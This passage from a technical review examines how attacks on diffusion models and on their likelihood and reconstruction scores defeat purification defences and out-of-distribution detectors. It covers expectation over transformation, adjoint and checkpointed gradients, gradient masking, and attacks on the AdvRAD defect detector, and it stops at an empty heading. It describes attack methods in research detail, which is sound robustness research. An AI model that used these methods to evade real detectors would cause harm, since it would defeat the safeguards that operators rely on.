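The Gaussian example used earlier for reconstruction scores, with ID pixels of variance 1 and α² = β² = 0.5, shows how quickly averaging helps. For one draw of the noise, the squared error on a pixel is 0.25 (x − n)². Its gradient is 0.5 (x − n), which averages to 0.5 x. PGD uses only the sign, so a single draw gives the right direction whenever x − n has the same sign as x. This happens for 75% of pixels. With K draws the share is

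1/2 + arctan(√K) / π

which is 90% for 10 draws, 93% for 20 and 97% for 100. Each PGD step also uses new noise, so some of the mistakes cancel over the course of the attack even when K = 1.

Yue Gao and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that many existing defences that randomly transform the input had too little randomness to withstand even standard PGD without EOT. They also found that such a defence protects less as the model behind it becomes less sensitive to the random transformation.

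Gradients through a long chain of random denoising steps are much noisier than gradients taken directly from the denoising errors. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) computed each gradient ten times and compared the directions. They report that gradients through DiffPure, a defence that denoises in about 100 random steps, are more than 640 times as random as those of a classifier built directly on the denoising errors. That classifier's repeated gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.985, even with one noise draw at each noise level. The variational bound adds up the same kind of errors, so an attack on it would probably need very few draws.

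### An attack on Gaussian pixels

Averaged over the noise, the error on a pixel in this example is 0.25 x² + 0.25. Only x² depends on the image, so an attacker who wants a lower OOD score moves every pixel towards zero. Suppose the budget is 0.06. For pixel values between −1 and 1, this is close to the usual 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE*, used it to attack likelihoods. The average size of a pixel, E|x|, is 0.798, so the mean of x² falls by

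2 × 0.06 × 0.798 − 0.06² ≈ 0.092

For images of 3,072 independent pixels, the mean of x² has a standard deviation of √(2/3072) = 0.0255 across images. The attack shifts this mean by about 3.6 standard deviations, although no pixel changes by more than 0.06. For larger images the shift stays the same but the standard deviation shrinks, so at 64×64 the shift would be 7.2 standard deviations.

Suppose that OOD pixels have variance 1.1 and that the detector averages over enough draws to make the noise negligible. Its AUROC is 0.996 without an attack. The AUROC drops to about 0.53 if the attacker moves every pixel of the OOD images towards zero, and to about 0.006 if they also move every pixel of the ID images away from zero.

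Randomness in the detector does not prevent the attack. Using a single noise draw per image doubles the score's natural spread, so the same attack moves the score by only 1.8 standard deviations. But the extra spread also lowers the detector's AUROC to 0.91 before the attack, and attacking the OOD images still reduces it to about 0.52.

Real pixels are strongly correlated, so the example shows the mechanism but doesn't give a realistic size for the effect. Real photographs vary much more in brightness and contrast than images of independent pixels do, so the natural spread is larger and a given shift does less damage. But a trained denoiser is far more complicated than α x_t and may be more sensitive in some directions.

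### Gradients through a long chain

Backpropagation normally stores the network's activations at every denoising step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes. Several methods avoid this limit.

**The adjoint method** treats denoising as a differential equation. For an ODE dx/dt = F(x, t), the gradient a(t) of the final score with respect to x(t) obeys an equation of its own:

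da/dt = −(∂F/∂x)ᵀ a

The attacker solves this equation back along the denoising path, recomputing the images instead of storing them, so memory use stays constant. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses the version for random denoising to evaluate DiffPure, the defence it proposes. The gradient is exact in theory. In practice, both the denoising and the backward solution contain numerical errors, so the result can differ from the gradient of what the defence actually computes.

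**Checkpointing** stores only the intermediate images. The attacker then goes through the chain in reverse, rerunning each denoising step with the same noise as before and backpropagating through it. For a 32×32 image, the stored images for 1,000 steps take up about 12 megabytes. The gradient is exact up to rounding, but computing it requires one extra forward pass through the chain. *DiffAttack* (2023) uses a related algorithm that works through the chain in segments.

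An attacker can **use fewer denoising steps** to make the chain short enough for ordinary backpropagation. Lee and Kim call this a surrogate process. It removes the same total amount of noise, and the attacker then tests the perturbation on the full defence. Arvinte and colleagues similarly computed gradients with a 21-step solver, keeping the random vector in the likelihood estimate fixed, then checked the results with 1,001 steps.

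**Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces its derivative in the backward pass with that of a simpler function, usually the identity. Using the identity assumes that a purifier's output is close to its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this assumption is reasonable for blurring and JPEG compression but not for diffusion purifiers, which make larger, structured changes even to clean images.

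The identity approximation has a worse problem with reconstruction scores. The gradient of the squared pixel error is

∇‖x − x̂(x)‖² = 2 (I − J)ᵀ (x − x̂)

where J is the derivative of the restoration with respect to the input. If J is the identity, the gradient is exactly zero and the attack never moves. Setting J to zero instead gives a usable direction, which pulls the image towards its restoration. Even a usable approximation may be weak. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, tested a diffusion-based detector of defects in manufactured products at a budget of 2/255. BPDA left its AUROC at 0.883, and ordinary PGD left it at 0.811.

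**One-step denoising** removes the problem. Write r for the difference x − x̂ after a single call to the denoiser, and J_n for the derivative of the predicted noise with respect to x_t. The gradient of the squared error is then

∇‖r‖² = 2 β_t J_nᵀ r

which takes one forward and one backward pass. The gradient of the variational bound is a weighted sum of such gradients over noise levels. An attacker can compute them one at a time, and memory does not grow with the number of levels. DUO's one-step pixel error has the same structure. DDPM-OOD, with its many-step restorations, is much more expensive to attack.

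### When a weak gradient looks like robustness

If an attack fails because its gradients are poor, the defence looks robust even if it isn't, a problem known as gradient masking. Lee and Kim showed how large the error can be by attacking four defences for CIFAR-10 classifiers with a perturbation size of 8/255. For each defence, they compared robust accuracy (the share of attacked images that the system still classifies correctly) under BPDA and under an attack that backpropagates directly through the defence or a shorter version of it.

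| Defence | Robust accuracy under BPDA | Under direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP (diffusion with guidance from the input) | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP (an earlier score-based purifier) | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO (a restoration network without diffusion) | 47.18% | 0.00% |

The adjoint method also overstated robustness. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients but 46.84% with the surrogate process. SODEF, a defence that adds an ODE to the classifier, had an accuracy of 57.76% with adjoint gradients, compared with 53.69% for the same classifier without the defence. With direct gradients, SODEF's accuracy was 49.28%, so the defence had made the classifier less robust.

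Testing a defense with weak gradients can also lead its designers to choose the wrong features. GDMP guides its denoising so that the result stays similar to the input. Under BPDA, robust accuracy was 75.23% without this guidance and 74.02% with guidance from a structural similarity measure, so the guidance seemed nearly harmless. With better gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without the guidance and 6.88% with it.

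Checkpointing can still be implemented incorrectly. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in all the earlier implementations they examined. One fault arose because a widely used solver rounds the time steps when converting them to a different number format, so the backward pass can query the denoiser at slightly different noise levels from the forward pass. Some implementations also ignored how the input affects denoising through guidance.

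MimicDiffusion is a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Backpropagating through the guidance requires second derivatives of the network, which standard software does not compute by default. The original evaluation therefore lacked meaningful gradients and reported a robust accuracy of 92.67%. With the missing gradients restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% when the system took a majority vote over 128 purifications, and 2.73% when any one wrong answer among the 128 counted as a successful attack. The same fault could affect attacks on OOD scores that already contain derivatives, such as the probability-flow likelihood.

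Some checks can reveal gradient masking. An attack with exact gradients should do at least as well as one with a crude approximation such as BPDA. An earlier checkpointed attack on DiffPure failed this check, leaving 36.91% robust accuracy where BPDA left 32.81%. After Kassis and colleagues repaired the gradients, robust accuracy fell to 17.19%. Chen and colleagues compared the size of their classifier's gradients with those of adversarially trained models, which learn from attacked images, and found them similar. They also found that a version of their model trained with a different loss had no robustness under the same attack, which showed that the attack could succeed. For an OOD detector, a simple test is to raise the perturbation budget until the attacker can replace the image entirely. The attack is broken if the robust AUROC does not then collapse.

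### The record of diffusion purification

Purification tries to remove an adversarial perturbation by adding noise to the input and then denoising it before classification. For CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise up to about a tenth of the way along the noising path. Nie and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between the clean and attacked distributions can only shrink as the noise increases. The theorem does not show that the divergence is small at the noise level DiffPure uses, and a higher level would erase the object the classifier must recognise.

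DiffPure's results looked very strong in 2022. On 512 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, it had a robust accuracy of 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture that used no extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reached 43.18% with a vision transformer. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with 20 EOT draws and adjoint gradients.

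When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising with the deterministic probability-flow ODE, robust accuracy fell to 39.86%. They attributed the difference to the protective effect of randomness. But random denoising also makes gradients noisier and harder to compute, so the gap could also have arisen because their attack on the random version was too weak.

The table shows later evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10. All rows except the last use a budget of 8/255. The first two rows use a smaller classifier than the others, so small differences between rows mean little.

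| Evaluation | Gradients | How many purifications count | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | one | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | fewer denoising steps | one | 46.84% |
| Chen and colleagues | checkpointed | one | 44.53% |
| Kassis and colleagues | checkpointed, repaired | majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | checkpointed, repaired | worst of ten | 17.19% |
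| Kassis and colleagues, low-frequency attack | checkpointed, repaired | majority of 128 | 3.13% |

Lee and Kim also found that PGD with EOT was a stronger attack on DiffPure than AutoAttack, which left it with 63.60% robust accuracy. Their improved defence, which purifies each image eight times, had a robust accuracy of 55.82%, compared with 66.01% for an adversarially trained classifier. On SVHN, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 34.30%, while adversarial training had 60.90%.

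Part of the drop to 17.19% comes from measuring worst-of-ten accuracy, which counts an attack as successful if any of ten purifications fails. If a perturbed image fools the system in 10% of purifications, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. This measure suits systems that allow repeated attempts, such as spam filters, but it is not comparable with accuracy on a single attempt. DDPM-OOD averages over 100 restorations, which makes it more like the majority vote.

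The low-frequency attack changes groups of neighbouring pixels together, so the added noise hides the changes less well. It keeps the LPIPS distance from the original below 0.05, a threshold earlier work used for changes people would not notice, but does not limit the change to each pixel. On ImageNet, it reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to 0% for all three classifiers. A defence that withstands changes of up to 8/255 per pixel may therefore fail against other changes that are just as hard to see.

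Researchers disagree about which part of the system fails. Chen and colleagues observed that attacked images did not make the diffusion model produce an object of a different class. The purifier left some of the perturbation in place, and they attribute the failure to the classifier's vulnerability to what remained. Kassis and colleagues argue that the attack steers the denoiser itself towards adversarial outputs. Their proof rewrites the attack's gradient as a change in the probabilities of different purified images. The same step would work for almost any smooth random preprocessing, so the proof does not show how far an attacker can push the denoiser.

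Whether the classifier or the denoiser is the weaker component matters for OOD detection, because a reconstruction detector has no classifier after the denoiser and at most one other network, LPIPS. If Chen and colleagues are right that the classifier is weaker, a detector based on pixel error lacks the weakest component, but if Kassis and colleagues are right that the denoiser is vulnerable, the detector depends entirely on the component under attack. Results on classifiers cannot settle this for detectors. Placing a purifier in front of a separate anomaly detector has a different problem, because the purifier can remove the anomaly along with the adversarial perturbation.

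Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over all purifications, as EOT does, can give a poor direction, and they attack selected vulnerable purifications instead. Kassis and colleagues reran that attack with repaired gradients and found no clear advantage. On DiffPure, it left a majority-vote accuracy of 38.28%, compared with 39.45% for the standard attack, a difference of three images out of 256. On GDMP it did worse, leaving an accuracy of 25.39%, compared with 16.80% for the standard attack.

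Purifiers face dangers besides easy gradients, as *TARO* (2026) confirms. It reports 0.0% robust accuracy under the low-frequency attack for both one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model. The paper's proposed defence remained robust to perturbations made for that version of DiffPure, but transferred perturbations are a weaker test than a direct attack. The direct test used only 64 images, repeated three times.

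An attacker may need to average gradients over only a few random draws when the defence adds noise without denoising. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested Gaussian noise as a defence on pictures of web-shop pages that AI agents had to read. Accuracy was 39.6% against attackers who did not know about the defence and 12.1% against attackers who averaged their gradients over two draws.

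Evaluation standards still vary. *NADD* (2026), a new purifier, follows Lee and Kim's protocol with 20 draws. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA with EOT, because backpropagating through the denoising takes too much computation and every extra draw needs another full purification. Evaluations with BPDA have repeatedly overstated the robustness of diffusion purifiers for images, so these results are best read as upper limits on robustness.

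## What happens when the diffusion likelihood is attacked?

An attacker can greatly raise a photograph's diffusion likelihood with a small perturbation, but no experiment has measured how this affects a detector. The main evidence comes from a 2023 NeurIPS workshop study by Arvinte and colleagues, which concluded that the likelihood is robust, in a narrow sense of the word. The study's figures suggest that an attacker could still fool a likelihood detector, even one that adds a typicality test or a complexity correction.

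### Six attacks on one model

Arvinte and colleagues attacked a pretrained CIFAR-10 model from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), which reports an average of 2.99 bits per dimension for its best likelihood model on that dataset. Each attack looks for a perturbation δ, within an allowed set, that maximises log p(x + δ).

The attacks compute exact gradients by backpropagating through all 21 steps of a coarse ODE solver. The random vector in the divergence estimate stays fixed, so the computation is deterministic and the attacker doesn't need expectation over transformation (EOT). The Adam optimiser runs for up to 500 steps. Each Adam step takes about 34 seconds and 48 gigabytes of memory on a professional graphics card, so a full run can last nearly five hours.

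A perturbation found this way might work only because of errors from the coarse solver or from that one random vector. Arvinte and colleagues therefore recomputed the results with 1,001 solver steps and a new random vector at each step. They also measured each image's complexity as its PNG file size in bytes divided by the number of pixel values, which is about 1 for random noise and close to 0 for a plain colour.

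Two of the attacks resemble the usual attacks on classifiers. The near-sample attack starts from a CIFAR-10 test image and may change each pixel value by up to 0.06, or about 8/255 on the usual scale. The high-complexity attack uses the same starting images and pixel limit, but adds λ times the energy in the image's high spatial frequencies to the objective to reward fine detail. This term substitutes for PNG size, which has no useful gradient.

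The other four attacks explore the model more freely:

- The unrestricted attack starts from an all-zero (mid-grey) image and may produce any valid image.
- The random-region attack starts from random noise and may change each pixel value by up to 0.16, or about 20/255.
- The prior-only attack has the same start and budget but maximises only the Gaussian log-density of the ODE's endpoint, leaving out the integral.
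- Reverse integration follows the ODE from a photograph to its endpoint, changes each entry of that noise vector by up to 0.16, and runs the ODE backwards to get a new image. The budget limits the change to the noise vector, so the image itself can change completely.

The table shows the example that the paper prints for each attack. Higher log-likelihoods mean that the model finds the image more probable.

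| Image | Budget | Log-likelihood per dimension, coarse solver | Log-likelihood per dimension, accurate solver | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified photograph | none | 2.38 | 2.33 | 0.802 |
| Near-sample | 0.06 | 3.77 | 3.49 | 0.783 |
| High-complexity (λ = 1) | 0.06 | 2.41 | 2.18 | 0.876 |
| Unrestricted | any valid image | 4.88 | 3.72 | 0.603 |
| Random-region | 0.16 | 1.37 | 1.27 | 0.831 |
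| Prior-only | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.858 |
| Reverse integration | 0.16 on the noise vector | 4.67 | 6.69 | 0.400 |

The near-sample attack worked. It kept most of its gain after the switch to the accurate solver and produced a slightly smoother version of the photograph. The unrestricted attack lost about half of its apparent gain after the switch, so it had partly exploited solver error.

These figures are easier to judge on the scale of bits per dimension. One step on the 0–255 pixel scale has a width of 2/256 = 2⁻⁷ when pixels run from −1 to 1, so

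bits per dimension = 7 − log p / (D ln 2)

where D = 3,072 and the logarithm is natural. The paper does not name the base of its logarithms, but its statements about the test average only make sense with natural ones. The model's average of 2.99 bits then corresponds to a log-likelihood of 2.78 per dimension. The near-sample attack moved the photograph from 3.64 bits, worse than average, to 1.96 bits, much better than average. Over the whole image this is a gain of about 5,100 bits. The gap between house numbers and photographs that Nalisnick and colleagues measured in Glow was about 3,300 bits.

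### What "robust" means here

Arvinte and colleagues call the likelihood robust because none of their attacks on 20 samples found an image with both high likelihood and high complexity. The attacks that raised the likelihood made the images simpler, and the one that kept them complex failed to raise the likelihood for most samples. On another photograph, raising λ from 0.1 to 3 increased the complexity from 0.794 to 0.857 and lowered the log-likelihood from 3.10 to 1.96. These results show that the bias towards simple images, which Serrà and colleagues found in ordinary test images, also holds when an attacker searches for exceptions.

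However, the paper sets no thresholds for "high". The near-sample image kept 98% of the original's complexity, while its likelihood rose from below the test average to well above it. Whether it counts as a complex image with a high likelihood depends on the thresholds chosen.

A counting argument explains part of the pattern. Probabilities sum to 1, so at most 2^k images can have a probability of 2^−k or more. Complex images vastly outnumber simple ones, so a model can't give most of them a high likelihood, but it can give one to a small minority, and an attacker needs to find only one such image.

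The search also gives little evidence about whether complex images with high likelihood exist, because it missed plain-coloured images with higher likelihood than the one it found. The unrestricted attack could have reached any valid image, but its printed example has a log-likelihood of 3.72. Arvinte and colleagues separately scored seven images of a single colour, which need no optimisation, and got values from 4.63 to 7.55, so the attack stopped far short of the maximum. Their appendix reports that neither the unrestricted attack nor reverse integration fully converged, and that the random-region attack sometimes diverged, which they interpret as a sign of gradient masking. The prior-only attack converged much better.

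Arvinte and colleagues also count it as a good sign that reverse integration sometimes produced meaningful images, in one case turning a vehicle into the silhouette of a cat. Classifiers trained to resist attacks show a similar effect, because fooling them requires changing what the image shows. But reverse integration makes every candidate by running the diffusion model's own image generator from a noise vector close to a typical one. Such a vector would usually decode to something like a CIFAR-10 image, whether or not the likelihood resists small pixel changes.

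Later work supports the link between likelihood and simplicity. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) introduces a sampler that seeks high-density images. It first generates a partly noisy image in the usual way, then follows the average direction of the random denoising process without adding more noise. For a CIFAR-10 model, its images had higher likelihoods than all 512 ordinary samples generated from the same partly noisy images. For larger images, it produced blank images when it stopped adding noise at a high noise level, cartoon-like drawings at a moderate level and blurry pictures at a low level, although the training data contained no cartoons.

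Karczewski and colleagues also blurred 192 photographs of faces at several strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it further. Across all 1,344 images, the likelihood had a 97% correlation with PNG file size, with smaller files more likely. The wide range of blur in the sample probably strengthened that correlation. The results still mean that an attacker can raise the likelihood with an ordinary blur filter and no access to the model.

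### From a higher likelihood to a missed detection

A detector that flags low likelihoods already accepts most CIFAR-10 photographs, so raising their likelihood does not attack it. An attacker has to start from an OOD image to evade the detector, or lower the likelihood of photographs to cause false alarms. The second approach was not tried in any of the six attacks. Arvinte and colleagues also report no robust AUROC.

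Their closest test of evasion is the random-region attack, which starts from noise. Even with a budget of 0.16, it never reached the average likelihood of real test images. A one-sided detector would probably still have flagged most of the attacked images. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the attack's gradients are unstable and noise is the easiest kind of OOD input for a likelihood to reject.

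House numbers are a more relevant starting point, but they already pass a one-sided threshold without an attack. Heng and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.091 on unmodified SVHN images. An attack matters more when the likelihood ranks the two datasets correctly, as when a model trained on house numbers has to reject photographs. The near-sample attack's gain of 1.67 bits per dimension suggests that small perturbations could make many of these photographs pass as in-distribution, although that figure comes from one example with a different model.

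Some recent detectors are still one-sided. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses a flow-matching likelihood to catch synthetic queries sent to copy an energy system's intrusion detector, and it flags a query only when its likelihood falls below the range seen for legitimate queries. An attacker could therefore evade it by raising the likelihood of the queries, even above that range.

Attacks on older flow models could make real images look unlikely and noise look likely. In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2020) used PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255 to raise the negative log-likelihood of CIFAR-10 images under a flow from 3.4 to about 2 million bits per dimension. They also lowered that of a noise image to 4.2 bits per dimension, close to the value for real photographs.

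The nearest equivalent for diffusion models is an attack on a classifier. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) trained a diffusion model that takes a class label as input. They classified each image by computing its probability-flow likelihood under each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels and choosing the label that gave the highest value. Accuracy was 95.04% on unmodified images and 0% under PGD at 8/255, on a sample of 216 images. They computed gradients with the adjoint method and checked them against numerical estimates. A forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes.

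Lee and Kim later found that adjoint gradients can make a defence look stronger than it is, but that concern does not apply here because this attack succeeded on every image. The result shows that small perturbations can reorder the likelihoods for different labels. It does not show how far the overall likelihood moved, because a small change can flip a classifier's answer when two labels have nearly equal likelihoods, but fooling a detector with a fixed threshold takes a larger change.

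### A typicality test under attack

If we take 2.78 as the average log-likelihood per dimension, the unmodified photograph in the table is 0.45 from the average and the near-sample image is 0.71 from it on the other side. The attacked image is therefore more anomalous than the original under the typicality test, which penalises distance from the average in either direction, but less anomalous under a one-sided threshold. The image from reverse integration is 3.91 from the average and would stand out clearly.

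This protection works only against an attacker who maximises the likelihood and ignores the test. If the attacker scales the near-sample perturbation by a fraction s, the log-likelihood changes continuously from 2.33 at s = 0 to 3.49 at s = 1, so it equals 2.78 at some s in between. The typicality score is then zero, lower than that of almost any real photograph, and the perturbation is smaller than the full one.

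House numbers start out more likely than the average photograph, so the attacker has to make them less likely. Random noise is enough. If the attacker adds an independent whole number between −4 and 4 to each pixel value on the 0–255 scale, the noise has nine equally likely values and an entropy of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits per dimension. No model can describe random data in fewer bits on average than their entropy. Ignoring pixels that hit pure black or white, every model must therefore assign the noisy house number at least 3.17 bits per dimension on average, which is more than the 2.99 bits this model assigns to the average photograph.

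The unmodified house number is below the average and the noisy one is above it, so a smaller amount of noise would put it close to the average. This would take less than half of the usual 8/255 budget and no gradients. Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.790 for a typicality test on unmodified SVHN images. With the right amount of noise on each image, the house numbers would look more typical than nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs, and the robust AUROC would be close to 0. Nobody has run this experiment, but the expected result can be calculated from just the entropy of the noise and the model's average likelihoods.

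The same reasoning gives a simple false-alarm attack on the one-sided threshold. Uniform integer noise from −8 to 8 takes 17 values, so its entropy is 4.09 bits. Adding it would move an average photograph at least 1.1 bits per dimension towards the alarm. This agrees with Bomatter and colleagues' finding that likelihood detects photographs with added pixel noise almost perfectly. That sensitivity is a weakness if the operator wants to accept slightly noisy photographs.

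### The complexity-corrected score

Arvinte and colleagues suggest that scaling the image's complexity and subtracting it, as Serrà and colleagues do, would make the likelihood safe for "adversarially robust out-of-distribution detection", but they did not test this. They argue that an attacker has to simplify the image to raise its likelihood, and that the correction would then cancel the gain.

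A general form of the corrected score is

S_k(x) = −log₂ p(x) − k · L(x)

where both terms are in bits per dimension, L is the compressed size and k is the scale. Serrà and colleagues use k = 1. Arvinte and colleagues measure complexity in bytes, so L is eight times their figure. An attacker who wants to make an image look familiar has to lower S_k, and so needs the sum log₂ p + k · L to rise. The likelihood and the complexity don't both have to increase.

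The table compares published examples of the near-sample and high-complexity attacks with the unmodified photograph, in bits per dimension. Both attacks use the same kind of starting image and budget, so they can be compared directly.

| Attack | Change in log₂ p | Change in L | Change in corrected score (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-sample | +1.67 | −0.15 | −1.52 |
| High-complexity | −0.22 | +0.59 | −0.38 |

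Correcting for file size cancels only about 9% of the near-sample attack's gain, because the attack made the image much more likely while hardly changing its file size. Simple images tend to be more likely across a whole dataset, but that tendency does not determine how much likelihood changes with file size when a single image is altered slightly.

The high-complexity attack failed by Arvinte and colleagues' standard because it lowered the likelihood. But it also increased the file size by more than enough to offset this, so the corrected score fell and the image looked more in-distribution than before.

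Changing the scale k does not help, because at every k at least one of the two attacks lowers the corrected score S_k. The near-sample attack changes S_k by −1.67 + 0.15k, which is negative for k below about 11. The high-complexity attack changes it by 0.22 − 0.59k, which is negative for k above about 0.37. If the paper's logarithms are in base 2, these limits shift slightly but the conclusion is the same.

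Neither attack targeted the corrected score, so one that maximised log₂ p + k · L directly should do better. The attacker could already use the high-frequency reward as a differentiable substitute for file size. However, these are single examples that start from an ID photograph. Whether a change of 0.38 or 1.52 bits is enough to make a house number pass as ID depends on the gap between the two datasets' corrected scores, which no paper reports for this model. The scores overlap even without an attack, as the correction gave AUROCs of 0.921 and 0.782 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN in two studies.

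### Cheaper attacks

The computation needed for Arvinte and colleagues' gradients may have discouraged larger tests. But an attacker can raise the likelihood without solving the ODE, because lowering the denoising errors raises the variational bound. Chen and colleagues do this as a defence. Before classifying an image, they adjust it within a small l-infinity budget to reduce the denoiser's error. Each step uses one random noise level and one noise draw, so it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

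Moving attacked images towards higher likelihood before classifying them raised the classifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 35.94% to 75.67%. The same procedure is an evasion attack on a likelihood detector, because it also moves OOD images towards higher likelihood.

The same shortcut exists for flow matching. *Aligning Latent Spaces with Flow Priors* (2025) shows that minimising the flow-matching training loss with respect to the input has much the same effect as maximising the input's likelihood, without solving the ODE or computing the divergence. The paper uses this to train other networks, but an attacker could use it against a detector such as *FlowGuard*.

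Arvinte and colleagues named flow matching as a target for future attacks. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have attacked a diffusion or flow-matching likelihood as an OOD score and reported a robust AUROC. Researchers are still documenting failures on unmodified data. For example, *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that flow models for speech also assign high likelihoods to OOD samples.

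A useful test would need only existing methods. It would perturb both photographs and house numbers, raising the OOD score of the photographs and lowering that of the house numbers, the same objective that Cao and colleagues used against industrial defect detectors. It could find the perturbations with gradients from the denoising errors, which take little compute, and then score the perturbed images with the full ODE likelihood. Each correction to the likelihood would need its own attack, because a perturbation that maximises the plain likelihood can fail a typicality test that a slightly smaller perturbation would pass.

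## What happens when reconstruction scores are attacked?

Attacks on reconstruction scores have produced opposite results. AdvRAD, which detects factory defects by restoring each image with a diffusion model, kept most of its AUROC under small perturbations. Detectors of AI-generated images that also rely on reconstruction error failed almost completely. The most likely reasons for the difference are that AdvRAD's reconstruction errors are large compared with the attacker's budget and that it adds Gaussian noise before restoring the image. Nobody appears to have attacked the best-known diffusion scores for OOD detection.

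### A defect detector that mostly held up

Industrial anomaly detection is a form of OOD detection. The ID data are photographs of flawless products, and the OOD inputs are photographs of damaged ones. Cao and colleagues designed AdvRAD for this task and trained its diffusion model on flawless products only. It scores a 256×256 image as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise up to step 100 of 1,000.
2. Restore the image with a single call to the denoiser.
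3. Compute the squared difference between the input and the restoration at full size and at a half, a quarter and an eighth of that size.
4. Average the four error maps and smooth the result.
5. Subtract the average error map of flawless products, and take the largest absolute difference anywhere in the image as the OOD score.

Taking the largest value suits small defects such as scratches, which would hardly change an average over the whole image.

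The PGD attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. It raised the scores of flawless products and lowered those of damaged ones. The table gives average AUROCs on three sets of product photographs, MVTec AD (15 categories), ViSA (12) and BTAD (three). The comparison columns show the best result among four or five detectors that do not use diffusion.

| Collection | AdvRAD, no attack | AdvRAD, attacked | Best other detector, no attack | Best other detector, attacked |
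|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 0.939 | 0.811 | 0.992 | 0.023 |
| ViSA | 0.963 | 0.813 | 0.902 | 0.007 |
| BTAD | 0.932 | 0.878 | 0.943 | 0.152 |

After the attack, the other detectors gave almost every damaged product a lower anomaly score than the flawless ones. AdvRAD's results varied widely between products, which its averages don't show. On MVTec AD, its robust AUROC stayed above 0.9 in eight categories but fell to 0.390 for pills and 0.389 for cables. AUROC without an attack was a poor predictor of these drops. It was higher for pills (0.944) than for metal nuts (0.910), yet metal nuts still had 0.859 under attack.

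AdvRAD's budget of 2/255 is hard to compare directly with the 8/255 that Azizmalayeri and colleagues used with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, because AdvRAD's images have 64 times as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 images. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the whole perturbation vector can have a length of up to 3.5 for an AdvRAD image at 2/255, compared with 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255.

### Stronger attacks on the same detector

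AdvRAD draws fresh noise for each image, so Cao and colleagues also averaged the attack's gradients over 20 draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). This lowered the robust AUROC on ViSA from 0.813 to 0.739. The drop was much larger for some products, from 0.724 to 0.512 for cashews and from 0.633 to 0.462 for candles.

AutoAttack lowered AdvRAD's AUROC more than PGD did. Cao and colleagues tested it on four MVTec AD categories (bottles, grids, toothbrushes and wood), where the AUROC under PGD averaged 0.969. The standard version of AutoAttack reduced the average to 0.801, and the version for randomised defences reduced it to 0.756. Toothbrushes fell from 0.958 under PGD to 0.658. These four categories were among the six most robust under PGD, so the results probably overstate the detector's robustness. If the other eleven lost as much under the version for randomised defences, the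 average over all 15 would be about 0.60 instead of 0.811, but nobody has measured this.

The score's design may also make PGD weak. Because the score is a maximum, its gradient at each step comes only from the place in the image with the largest error. When an attacker lowers that error, another part of the defect may then set the score. Lowering many of the largest errors together would probably work better, but Cao and colleagues report no such attack.

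### What the added noise does

Cao and colleagues attribute AdvRAD's robustness to the added noise, which should dominate the perturbation so that the denoiser removes both. With the paper's noise schedule, the noise at step 100 has a standard deviation of about 43 on the 0–255 pixel scale, while the attacker can change each value by at most 2.

That comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because a perturbation's effects add up across the image. Suppose an observer knows the pattern of the perturbation and wants to tell from the noisy image whether it is present. The best statistical test shifts by the length of the perturbation divided by the noise's standard deviation, which here is

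2 × √196,608 / 43 ≈ 20 standard deviations

The number under the root is the count of pixel values in the image. The noise therefore hides the perturbation at each pixel, but the pattern across the whole image is still easy to recover. AdvRAD's robustness depends on the denoiser responding little to such patterns, which noise alone cannot guarantee.

More noise helped up to a point. For the same four MVTec AD categories, the robust AUROC under PGD averaged 0.917 with noise at step 50, 0.969 at step 100 and 0.974 at step 200. But detection without an attack got worse, with the AUROC over all 15 categories falling from 0.939 at step 100 to 0.914 at step 200 and 0.879 at step 300.

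The type of noise seems to matter even more. AnoDDPM, a 2022 anomaly detector that uses smoothly varying simplex noise, was far less robust than AdvRAD. Cao and colleagues converted its map of local errors into one score per image and used a single denoising step, as in AdvRAD. Under the same PGD attack, its AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 0.832 to 0.353. With AdvRAD's scoring method, it fell from 0.840 to 0.231. The remaining gap to AdvRAD's 0.811 probably comes mainly from the noise, which may be too smooth to mask a fine-grained perturbation in the denoiser's input. They attacked only the one-step version, so the robustness of AnoDDPM with its usual many denoising steps is unknown.

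### Why purifying first does not work

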